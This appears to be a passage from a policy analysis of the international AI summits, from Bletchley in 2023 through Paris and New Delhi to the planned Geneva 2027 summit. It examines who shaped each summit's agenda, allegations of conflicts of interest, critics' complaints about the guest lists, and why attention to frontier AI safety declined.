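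|---|---|
| Late March | The white paper appears, as does an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments |
| April | The government sets up the taskforce |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes a statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| Early June | Sunak announces the summit |
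| Later in June | Ian Hogarth takes over the taskforce, which turns towards safety |
| Around the end of August | Matt Clifford joins the technology department to prepare the summit |
| 4 September | The government publishes the summit's five objectives |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place |

The government had chosen safety as the subject by the time it announced the summit. The press release quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on the importance of a "Global Summit on AI Safety". People who joined the effort later may have influenced the programme, but they could not have influenced the choice of subject.

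### The meeting on 24 May

The official record of the meeting is a joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Sunak and the three company heads discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". According to Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI*, Sunak had not publicly acknowledged such a threat before. He also described Britain as "well placed to lead" the international discussion, but the statement does not mention a summit.

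Two later accounts of the meeting differ on who took the lead. Ritchie and colleagues, relying on a 2024 Politico article, write that the three executives discussed the severity of existential risk with Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), relying on two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that Sunak surprised the executives by turning to the risks after a polite conversation about economic opportunities, and that he invited them to a summit Britain was already planning for November.

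Both accounts could be partly true. Sunak may have raised the risks, and the executives may then have encouraged him to host the summit. But the accounts differ on who had the idea, and everyone in the room had an interest in the answer. Officials look better if the prime minister was ahead of the industry, and the companies look more responsible if they asked governments to act.

The dates also raise a doubt about TIME's version, in which Sunak asked why the executives had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. This must be the Center for AI Safety's statement, which came out six days after the meeting. Sunak could have seen an advance copy, since organisers collect signatures before they publish. Or the sources, speaking more than a year later, may have merged two conversations. If so, the invitation to the summit could also have come later, and readers cannot ask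 the sources because they are anonymous.

### Hogarth, Clifford and de Zoete

Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, had signed the letter calling for a pause and written in the Financial Times that "we are not powerless to slow down this race". His appointment shows which way the government was already moving, since ministers knew his views when they chose him.

Hogarth also changed whose advice the government heard. Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, told MPs on 8 November that Hogarth had built an advisory board around the taskforce and that officials got to know Yoshua Bengio through it (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). The government later persuaded Bengio to chair the summit's scientific report. This is close to the process Haas described.

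Meanwhile the government had abolished the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Mian said the members' terms had ended. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, replied that it is normal to replace people whose appointments end.

Clifford, one of the two British sherpas, led the negotiations at the summit, according to TIME. He ran the investment company Entrepreneur First. He told the MPs that Sunak had acted because the technology was about to change quickly. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, companies would spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models due in 2024, and nobody could predict what those models would be able to do.

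Clifford was giving the official case for the summit, which it had been his job to make. He had also joined the department only about ten weeks earlier, so he was explaining someone else's reasons for the original decision. He said that in the summer the organisers would probably have been content just to put AI safety on the international agenda, a goal the summit had met before any government signed anything.

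Henry de Zoete advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street. His official UK government biography, *Henry De Zoete*, says he led the national AI strategy, including the summit and the new AI Safety Institute. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) traces his career through Conservative politics and the Vote Leave campaign, where he was digital director. He has since returned to government and now runs the institute, which has been renamed the AI Security Institute.

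Nitarshan Rajkumar, a less prominent official, may have mattered as much. He had advised the technology department and its predecessor since 2022, before the white paper appeared, and UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) calls him a leading figure behind the summit. But no published document shows what he or de Zoete recommended that spring.

These accounts of who led what are compatible because the men did different jobs. Most date from after the summit, when it looked like a success and people had reason to claim or share the credit, so the accounts may name more leaders than they would have if it had failed.

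### Allegations about networks and money

In autumn 2023 The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, investigated the taskforce, which it called "the group driving the summit agenda". It alleged that the group was "riddled with conflicts of interest" and under the combined influence of large technology companies and effective altruism. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors fund much of the research on extreme risks from AI.) The allegations concern four people:

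- Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million. Christiano was then an employee of OpenAI and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and he shared a home with its executive director.
- Clifford's company had taken investment from Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders.
- Bengio's research institute, Mila, had received about $10 million from Google since 2016.
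- David Krueger, a researcher on the taskforce, had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism.

Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* published the findings and referred readers to a Politico article about the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's AI plans and about Christiano's Alignment Research Center. The Citizens had cited the same article, so the two investigations aren't fully independent.

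Most of the facts come from public documents, and the people or organisations involved had disclosed some of the connections themselves. The Citizens linked to Open Philanthropy's page on the OpenAI grant, where the funder disclosed its relationships, to Google's announcements about Mila, and to press reports on the investments.

Byline Times went beyond the evidence when it wrote that Krueger had "personally received" the $2.3 million. That figure is the total of five grants in The Citizens' document, which doesn't specify whether any of the money was income. Grants to academics usually pay for students, staff and equipment.

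The allegations are weakest on who influenced the agenda. The documents do not show any of the four asking for an agenda item, or an official adding one for them. The outside experts also came too late to have chosen the subject, because Sunak had already announced a summit on safety before Hogarth took over the taskforce and recruited his advisory board.

They could still have influenced the programme, and the best evidence for this concerns the Alignment Research Center, which the government named as a partner for the taskforce. Its evaluation team, ARC Evals, was one source of the scaling policies on the programme, but Anthropic was another, so the centre may not be why they were included.

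The Citizens also treats ties to companies and ties to effective altruism as one influence, though the two often favor different policies. Bengio wanted governments to be able to license or halt the most capable systems, and Hogarth wanted to slow the race. A company hoping to avoid regulation would not obviously have chosen either man. The Citizens answers that large companies gain from strict rules, which keep out smaller rivals, and from talk of doom, which distracts from existing harms. That is possible, but by that reasoning almost any policy on frontier AI would count as evidence of company influence.

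The technology department did not respond when Byline Times asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, or what the department's rules on conflicts of interest meant in practice. The taskforce had said in a progress report that all appointments would comply with the department's normal policy. Publishing what each adviser had declared would have been more useful, but the taskforce did not do so. Neither The Citizens nor Byline Times printed a reply from any of the four.

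A few weeks later, Clifford rejected the broader charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes public rules to its own advantage. He told MPs that only companies building unusually powerful systems would face unusual scrutiny. The MPs did not ask him about the DeepMind founders' investment.

### Sunak's post at Anthropic

Two years after the summit, Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic, one of the three companies at the May meeting. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government had noted speculation about such a move just after Bletchley. Gill wrote in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that the effort behind the event suggested Sunak was thinking about his legacy and perhaps his future.

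Former ministers had to seek official advice before taking such jobs. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business appointment application* (2025) calls Sunak "the driving force" behind the summit. The committee found that he had met Anthropic only once in office, at the May meeting, apart from possible contact at large events. It also found that he had made no decision specific to the company, and concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for what he had done in office.

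The committee was still concerned that Sunak might appear to give Anthropic unfair access and influence, and that people could think some of his policies had benefited such a company. It advised that, for two years after leaving office, he should not lobby the British government for Anthropic, advise the company on government contracts or initiate contact with the government for the company. That period ended in July 2026. A ban on using privileged information has no end date. Sunak said Anthropic had approached him after he stepped down as Leader of the Opposition, and that he would give his pay to a charity he had founded with his wife.

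The committee relied on information from Sunak, Anthropic and the Cabinet Office. On that evidence, it is reasonable to reject the idea that Sunak held the summit in return for a job. The committee did not examine whether Anthropic and the other companies influenced the agenda. They could have done so without offering him anything, because an executive can change a prime minister's mind in one meeting.

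### The guest list

On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Sunak to call the summit a "missed opportunity". The data campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter, and Computer Weekly listed Amnesty International, Mozilla and Liberty among the signatories. In the text quoted by UNI Global Union, the signatories complained of a "closed-door event" about remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". The letter's organisers said in Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI.

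Clifford had already attributed the limit of 100 guests to the small venue, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. The venue's size does not explain which people attended. Mian gave MPs a fuller answer, saying that officials had published the list of civil society groups that attended and that those groups did not all worry about the same kind of risk. He thought press reports had "massively oversold" the divide between present and future dangers.

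The summit gave some attention to existing harms. Clifford told the MPs that one roundtable included a demonstration of a model that gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. This answers the complaint that the summit ignored bias, but not the complaint that unions and affected groups had too few seats, since officials can present a problem without inviting the people it affects.

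Clifford said the organisers invited only nine companies to the more exclusive second day: the seven that had made safety pledges to the White House, the French company Mistral, and Elon Musk's AI company. The official list has ten, apparently because it counts Google DeepMind separately from Google. The organisers therefore filled most of the company places from an American list of volunteers.

Some Conservatives opposed inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean much less, Ritchie and colleagues report. Clifford denied that China's absence from the session on testing reflected a disagreement. He said the organisers had always planned that session for like-minded countries, because Western and Chinese AI companies did not serve each other's markets, and that a Chinese minister attended a parallel session on the scientific report.

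### The focus on frontier AI

AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, objected to the summit's subject as well as its guest list. In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, Marsh argued that well-funded organisations with links to technology companies were already promoting frontier risks, so a government should have acted as a counterweight. He compared the €113 million that technology companies spent in a year on lobbying the EU with the roughly €2 million a year that came from one of the main funds for civil society campaigning on AI. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets a whole industry's lobbying against a single fund, though the gap is surely large.

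Marsh did not reject everything the summit produced. He thought that government testing of models could help to enforce the EU's rules, provided that it also covered matters such as working conditions and environmental effects. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) later took a similar position, accepting that long-term risks deserve attention but objecting to the "outsized resources" of longtermism and effective altruism. (Longtermism gives great weight to the interests of future generations.)

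Defenders of open-source models also feared that rules for frontier AI would concentrate power in the few companies able to comply. Ritchie and colleagues trace this concern to a 2023 essay by Jeremy Howard. As Clifford summarised the case to MPs, people can inspect and adapt an open model, and they don't have to depend on a small number of American firms. He named open release first among the questions the summit had left unresolved.

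The organisers had invited Mistral partly to represent the open-source side, and Meta, which also released open models, attended. The summit recommended no limits on open release. The unions had no companies to make their case at the second day's session, and their campaign achieved much less.

The organisers mainly answered critics of the summit's subject by saying that nobody else was dealing with it. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said there had been no in-depth work "solely on the Frontier". The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said existing international and national processes were the best place to address other risks. Clifford listed discussions of AI at the G7, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations, but said Bletchley was the first international meeting to concentrate on safety.

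This is fair as a claim about governments, and Marsh's examples of well-funded work on frontier risks are mostly private organisations. But the answer depended on other processes dealing properly with everything else, and MPs doubted that Britain's processes did. Clark pointed out that a voluntary scheme for public bodies to disclose their use of algorithms had produced only six reports in over a year. Mian could not say whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with deepfakes.

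The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* accepted that concerns about the dominance of great powers and rich companies were legitimate, but still judged the summit a very good idea. These judgements are consistent, because a government can choose a neglected subject and still invite too narrow a group to discuss it.

### Rival explanations

Four explanations for the change in British policy recur in these accounts. They overlap, but each predicts something different.

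| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates had access | Advocates advise the government before June, and their own proposals reach the agenda | Scaling policies were on the programme; Hogarth had signed the pause letter | The taskforce's outside experts arrived after the announcement; the summit adopted no licences or compute limits |
| Companies lobbied | Executives meet ministers before the decision, and the summit avoids costly rules | The May meeting; voluntary commitments | Ministers already preferred light regulation in March |
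| ChatGPT caused alarm | Several governments act at about the same time | The United States, the EU and the G7 all took up advanced AI in 2023 | The white paper came four months after ChatGPT and still put growth first |
| Sunak wanted a global role | Britain chooses a subject that no other government leads, and does more abroad than at home | The speed of the summit; Sunak's personal involvement; no AI bill that autumn | Other subjects could also have given Britain a role |

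The lobbying explanation fits the timing, since Sunak announced the summit about two weeks after meeting the three executives. He also met the head of Google's parent company on 26 May, although the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) mentions growth and Britain's strengths in technology. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had visited the White House earlier that month, and the United States did not call a summit in response, so meeting the companies can't have been enough by itself to prompt one.

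TIME reports that after the May meeting British officials asked the companies for their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and a developer's most valuable property. The companies refused, and the government withdrew the request. Officials privately called the request a mistake and decided that keeping the companies friendly mattered more. The request is evidence that the companies did not control the agenda, but their refusal limited what the government could test.

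Public alarm explains the summit's timing better than Britain's role as host. *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (ITPro Today, 2023) reports that policymakers were "in a state of panic" in June, after hundreds of scientists and executives had signed the extinction statement. Advocates had organised that statement and the earlier letter on a pause, so they may have influenced Sunak more through public campaigning than through private access. Investigations of the taskforce's members would miss the influence of those campaigns.

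Sunak's ambition best explains why Britain hosted the meeting. In June he said he wanted the country to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". In October he said that Britain would "not rush to regulate", and Milligan and Deutsch reported that he was pressing other countries to put "catastrophic harm" in the declaration. This is roughly what a prime minister mainly seeking a role abroad would do, whereas one mainly worried about the danger might also have legislated. However, someone who sincerely thought it too early for a law might have acted as Sunak did.

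In British politics in 2023, proposals about compute were often requests for more of it, which made it awkward for campaigners to ask for a cap. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose*, for example, urged Britain to lead on AI and called for ten times the planned increase in national computing capacity.

The most plausible account combines these explanations. ChatGPT and the public warnings made extreme risk a respectable concern, the company heads confirmed it to Sunak in person, and he saw a subject on which Britain could lead. Advocates and officials then worked out the details of the programme. The evidence for their role is fairly good, but the account of the May decision depends on a few people's memories. Downing Street's briefing papers for the 24 May meeting would be better evidence. If they already mention a summit, the idea did not come from the executives that day.

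## What changed under new hosts in Paris and New Delhi

France and India both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and in Seoul their ministers joined the plan to identify risk thresholds. When they hosted summits, neither included thresholds in its summit's text. Many of the advocates who had lobbied Britain asked the new hosts for similar things but got less.

### Five workstreams in Paris

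Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for AI, led the preparations for the Paris summit. She had a doctorate in AI, had run the mobile phone industry's trade association, and had co-chaired France's AI commission. *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*, a briefing by the law firm Akin, gives the aim of each of the summit's five workstreams.

| Workstream | Aim |
|---|---|
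| Public interest AI | Build open public infrastructure that brings social, economic and environmental benefits |
| Future of work | Promote uses of AI that improve productivity and well-being |
| Innovation and culture | Support innovation across the economy, especially in the creative industries |
| Trust in AI | Build trust on the basis of a scientific consensus about safety and security |
| Global AI governance | Shape effective international governance |

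Safety was the whole subject at Bletchley, but in Paris it was part of the workstream on trust. Sessions ran in parallel, so no delegate could follow them all. The agenda did not mention AI escaping human control. Shortly before the summit, Bouverot said that there was no evidence of that risk and that public debate had moved on since Bletchley.

Her own priorities were a foundation to spread the benefits of AI, for instance through public datasets in neglected languages, and a coalition to measure and reduce AI's environmental impact. Governments would supply half of the foundation's money, and companies and philanthropists a quarter each. She thought companies had already made plenty of pledges, and preferred to make those consistent with each other and with regulation rather than seek new ones. The Future of Life Institute and the Centre for Future Generations asked the Paris summit for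 red lines and interim risk thresholds, but these had little chance of being adopted under this programme.

France also had commercial reasons for its choice. Its government and Mistral, the leading French AI developer, had lobbied for softer rules in the EU's AI Act, and Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, more than 1,000 people took part, about ten times as many as at Bletchley. The summit's size made agreement harder but suited France's aim of attracting investors.

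### The Paris statement

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the full statement with the names of 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The signatories' priorities were wider access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation without market concentration, jobs, the environment and international cooperation. On frontier AI, they mostly referred to earlier summits, commending Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety and noting "the voluntary commitments launched there". The only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to information integrity.

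The statement does not mention catastrophic harm, dangerous capabilities or thresholds. It mentions compute once, in a list of things that a new public interest initiative will support. The Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready by Paris, but the statement does not explain their absence. This counts against the prediction that scheduling the next meeting in advance makes promises more likely to be kept. Scheduling seems to have little effect if the next host is not interested in the result.

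### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign

JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported his warning that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". CSIS reports that the United States disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

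In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended, gives a slightly different list, citing a Times report that the United States had demanded no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The published statement mentions the environment and the United Nations several times but never mentions existential risk. France therefore met one of the three reported demands, but it had already dropped existential risk from its own agenda, so American pressure may have made no difference to the wording on risk.

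The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on national security. Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated these reasons almost word for word five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

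A year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which has even less on global governance and does not mention national security. If those gaps had been the deciding reason for its refusal in Paris, Britain should have refused again. In both years it made the same choice as the United States. Two cases are too few to prove that Britain was following the United States, and a second refusal might have seemed too damaging, but the official reasons for the Paris refusal cannot be the whole explanation.

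### Disappointment on all sides

Safety advocates objected to the organisation of the summit as well as its text. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that participants held hastily arranged talks on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris, and discussed the new International AI Safety Report in a back room. CSIS counted around 100 side events over about ten days, some of them on loss of human control. Many companies had published the frameworks they had promised in Seoul, but according to CSIS none presented its framework at the summit, and they used the stage to show new products instead.

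The Future of Life Institute urged governments not to sign the statement, which it thought vague and unambitious. Its president, Max Tegmark, complained in The Guardian's *'Engine of inequality'* that "asteroid denial is back in full swing". Britain's official reasons for not signing were fairly similar, but nothing suggests that the institute's appeal influenced them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a company statement. He wanted the next summit to prioritize keeping democracies ahead in AI, the technology's security risks, and its effect on the economy. The first would be awkward to discuss at a summit that China attends, since he meant preventing authoritarian states from leading in AI. He also wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans, which would have gone beyond the Seoul commitments.

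People with very different complaints applied the phrase "missed opportunity" to the Paris summit. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcomed the move away from existential threats but called Paris a missed opportunity. Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, put the phrase in their title with a question mark, and observed that the debate on AI's sustainability had entered international politics and would stay there. An expert quoted by Euronews (2025) regretted that the summit had not done more about unequal access to compute and digital infrastructure, especially in developing countries. Unions and campaigners had also called the Bletchley summit a missed opportunity. Disappointment is therefore poor evidence that a summit neglected any particular subject.

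Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he and many others in the safety community underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing. He advised them not to steer the Indian summit back towards Bletchley's aims, because combining extreme risks with diversity and social harms would weaken the results on each. He preferred separate channels for security risks, closely involving technical experts, and thought the United States would accept a narrow focus more easily. The Oxford memo had recommended keeping both subjects within the summit series, on two tracks.

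### The New Delhi Declaration

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes India's summit as more of a trade show than a policy conference and puts attendance at 300,000. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) put attendance at about 600,000 in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India.

The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has seven pillars, which the Indian government called "chakras", each with one or more voluntary products.

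| Pillar | Product |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and practices |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for sharing knowledge and practices |
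| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles on efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |

The endorsing governments only "take note of" or "recognize" these products, so endorsing the declaration does not mean joining them. Singh and colleagues report that just 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter itself.

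The declaration kept gaining endorsements after the summit. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 on 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had raised the total to 91 by 24 February, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). On 26 February, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU, which matches the total of 91 if it left out the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. On 12 March, Brookings reported endorsements from the United States and 91 others. The ministry's undated list also has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the fund.

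Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety in the four summits' main declarations and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. The Paris figure is right only if it includes the word "safe", and one of the six is the name of the Bletchley summit. The words "risk" and "harm" do not appear in the New Delhi text either, and "voluntary" appears ten times.

Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, all but Nigeria and Turkey also endorsed this one. Most of these governments have now signed one text that warns of catastrophic harm and another that does not mention risk. Their signatures show what they were willing to accept from a host, but are weak evidence of what they believe.

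### How India won American support

American endorsement was a diplomatic success for India, because the same administration had refused to sign in Paris. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI". According to Brookings, the endorsement may still show some openness to voluntary cooperation.

The declaration's wording probably helped, because it avoids or softens nearly everything that the United States had reportedly disliked in Paris. India had a working group on inclusion, but the corresponding pillar in the declaration is about "access", and DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's note, points out that the text omits "inclusivity". The declaration doesn't mention the United Nations either. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's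 next for AI governance?* (2026) found this omission striking, because the UN's new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue were about to start work. The declaration treats the environment as a matter of energy efficiency.

India's working group on safe and trusted AI proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared repository for testing and evaluating AI systems in developing countries. Governments later endorsed the idea as the "Trusted AI Commons", which still included tools and benchmarks. The new name was already in the draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February, and nobody has said publicly who asked for the change. This is mildly encouraging for advocates, because much of the proposal survived the name change.

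### Company pledges in New Delhi and Seoul

The companies made two promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The first, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), is to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their AI systems, to help policymakers understand AI's effects. The second, as Singh and colleagues describe it, is to strengthen the testing of AI systems in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts.

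Thirteen companies signed. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* names seven that had also signed in Seoul (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four Indian developers (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket).

| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original signatories | 16 | 13 |
| What companies publish | A safety framework with risk thresholds | Aggregated information about use |
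| What they test | Whether a model poses severe risks | How well AI works across languages and cultures |
| When they must stop | When safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | No such condition |

Neither of the New Delhi promises concerns severe risk or requires a company to hold back a model, so Fortune's description of them as "a pair of safety commitments" overstates them. They did not replace the Seoul commitments, but they added nothing to them. India could have asked the same companies for stricter thresholds or outside checks but did not.

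The promise on languages has turned out to be useful for safety anyway. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cited it in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on testing whether AI models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Emerging evidence suggests that safeguards can work less well outside English. The fault could lie in the underlying model or in the filters a company adds to the finished product, so the Forum recommends testing the two separately.

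Several groups thought these commitments reflected their own work. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, called the promise on languages a testament to years of research and advocacy. Partnership on AI said that the summit's emphasis on usage data reflected its own recommendations, although it attributed that emphasis to the declaration, which does not mention usage data. Both claims are plausible, but India has 22 official languages and would have had reason to want better testing even without advocacy.

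The first promise required little new from Anthropic, at least, because the company was already publishing usage data. It had released its Economic Index, which tracks the tasks people use its models for, in the week of the Paris summit, a year before New Delhi. The promise also covered part of what Amodei had wanted from the next summit, the measurement of AI's economic effects. The New Delhi summit did not adopt his request that governments enforce transparency about safety plans.

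### How advocates adapted

Some advocates responded to the new hosts by getting closer to the official preparations. In autumn 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held a closed-door dialogue in New Delhi with two Indian think tanks, Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation. India's technology ministry designated it an official pre-summit event. According to the Oxford Martin School, attendees included the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the Indian government's principal scientific adviser, and representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British AI institute.

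The organisers called the event "Science, Safety and Society". One of its three panels was on safety, and the others were on inclusion and the future of work, subjects India had already chosen. The safety panel discussed caste-based bias as well as the governance of advanced systems. The Oxford Martin School said the findings would feed into deliberations on the summit's outputs. It has not publicly identified any passage in the declaration that came from them, and the declaration four months later did not contain the word "safety".

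Abhishek Singh, a senior official at the technology ministry, attended the dialogue and met the Oxford group privately. He had co-chaired the governance working group for Paris with the French diplomat Henri Verdier, as the statement on Asians in Tech shows. An advocate who got to know him in that group would have had a contact in the next host's government, which is one way that taking part in successive summits helps advocates.

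Side events were easier to join. Brookings reports that AI Safety Connect, The Future Society and other groups held conversations in New Delhi on safety and evaluation. Much of the discussion was about the technical problem of models becoming too capable for the tests meant to measure them. This was more practical than the discussion of existential risk at Bletchley, and easier to fit into a summit on trust and adoption.

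Other advocates changed the argument. *The Essential Convergence*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, presents a report proposing a compact against AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and AI that escapes human control. Its safeguards include testing before release, protection of model weights and incident reporting. The report appeals to "demand-side" countries, which buy AI systems and control access to their markets, and argues that they can influence the rules without building frontier models. In *Geneva 2027 AI Summit*, the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace describes sharing two complementary papers, one on extreme risks and one on "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls for itself.

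Trust and market access are fairly natural arguments for testing, since a country that depends on foreign models has an interest in knowing whether they are safe. Sovereignty is a riskier argument for anyone who wants to limit compute. Kratsios used it in New Delhi to sell American chips, presenting them as a route to "strategic autonomy". A government that accepts this argument will want more compute, and may see a global cap as a way for rich countries to keep their lead.

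India's plans made it unlikely to propose a compute cap. It set a target of 100,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI, by the end of 2026. If each matched an Nvidia H100 and ran at 40% of its peak speed, together they would perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, 100 times Miotti's proposed cap. Many users would probably share the chips, so no single training run need come near that total.

### The argument from development

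Indian officials and their supporters argue that the earlier summits focused on the companies and countries building frontier AI and neglected everyone else. Singh and colleagues ask how AI can reach poor communities, who controls the chips and data, and whether rules written around frontier developers would entrench those developers' lead. Brookings also attributes the shift in focus to a fear of being excluded by economic barriers, regulation or AI systems that don't suit local needs. S. Krishnan, the top official at India's technology ministry, said opening the summit to the public was a deliberate attempt to democratise it.

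Carnegie India co-hosted the official dialogue with Oxford, so its scholars were judging India's work as insiders. Their point about Bletchley is still fair, because the Bletchley declaration was mainly about risks from frontier AI and the summit's guest list was short. But neglect of development is a reason to add subjects and doesn't explain why "safety" had to be dropped. India's own working group had treated safety as something developing countries needed.

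Konstantinos Komaitis, writing for DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, accepts much of India's case, crediting the summit with wider representation and a useful emphasis on health, farming and education. But he criticises the declaration for having no enforceable safety standards and no mechanisms to deal with biased systems, surveillance or lost jobs. He also found civil society and workers' organisations poorly represented, as did Hickok and colleagues in their report from inside the summit.

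Komaitis concedes that earlier summits did not produce binding standards either. His objections matter mainly because he wanted the broader agenda. Dropping extreme risk from the agenda did not lead to firm commitments on existing harms.

### How much was due to the host?

France changed the summit's focus before Americans elected Trump in November 2024, so his second administration cannot have caused the change. In July 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that France had already "deprioritized" the frontier risks that Bletchley had emphasised. That same month, the host of a Washington AI Network (2024) podcast introduced Bouverot as the leader of what the French were "calling an AI Action Summit". The Trump administration may still have changed the mood in Paris, and it refused to sign.

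But governments that were not hosting moved in a similar direction. Britain's new government, elected in July 2024, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name in June 2025. If Britain had hosted instead of France, the summit might well have concentrated on national security. Britain would probably still have said more than France did about extreme risk, since its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had warned that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic". The host seems to have made a large difference to the agenda, but some of the change would have happened under another host.

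The timing of the New Delhi summit doesn't help separate India's influence from that of the United States, because Trump was already in office while India prepared. The focus on development fits India's interests, while the absence of words such as "safety" fits American objections. The most likely explanation is that India chose the subjects and then accepted wording that would get everyone to sign. Drafts from before February 2026 could confirm or refute this by showing whether "safety" was removed after American comments.

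Every host had a commercial reason to emphasize AI's opportunities over its risks. Companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure by early 2025, and both France and India used their summits to announce investments. Safety became less prominent on the agenda between Bletchley and New Delhi even as models became much more capable, which suggests that evidence of danger was not driving the agenda.

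This evidence supports the prediction that a host's priorities matter more than the quality of the papers. The Future of Life Institute did worse in Paris than at Bletchley, even though it asked for less and had a longer record of company promises to build on. But so much else changed between the summits that comparing four hosts cannot show how large the effect is.

### Geneva 2027

Switzerland's plans bring back the word "safe", but apply it to the use of AI. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the summit's motto as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and sets two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". Limits on training concern development, so an advocate of a compute threshold would have to argue that nobody can use a model safely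 unless its developer has controlled the risks earlier.

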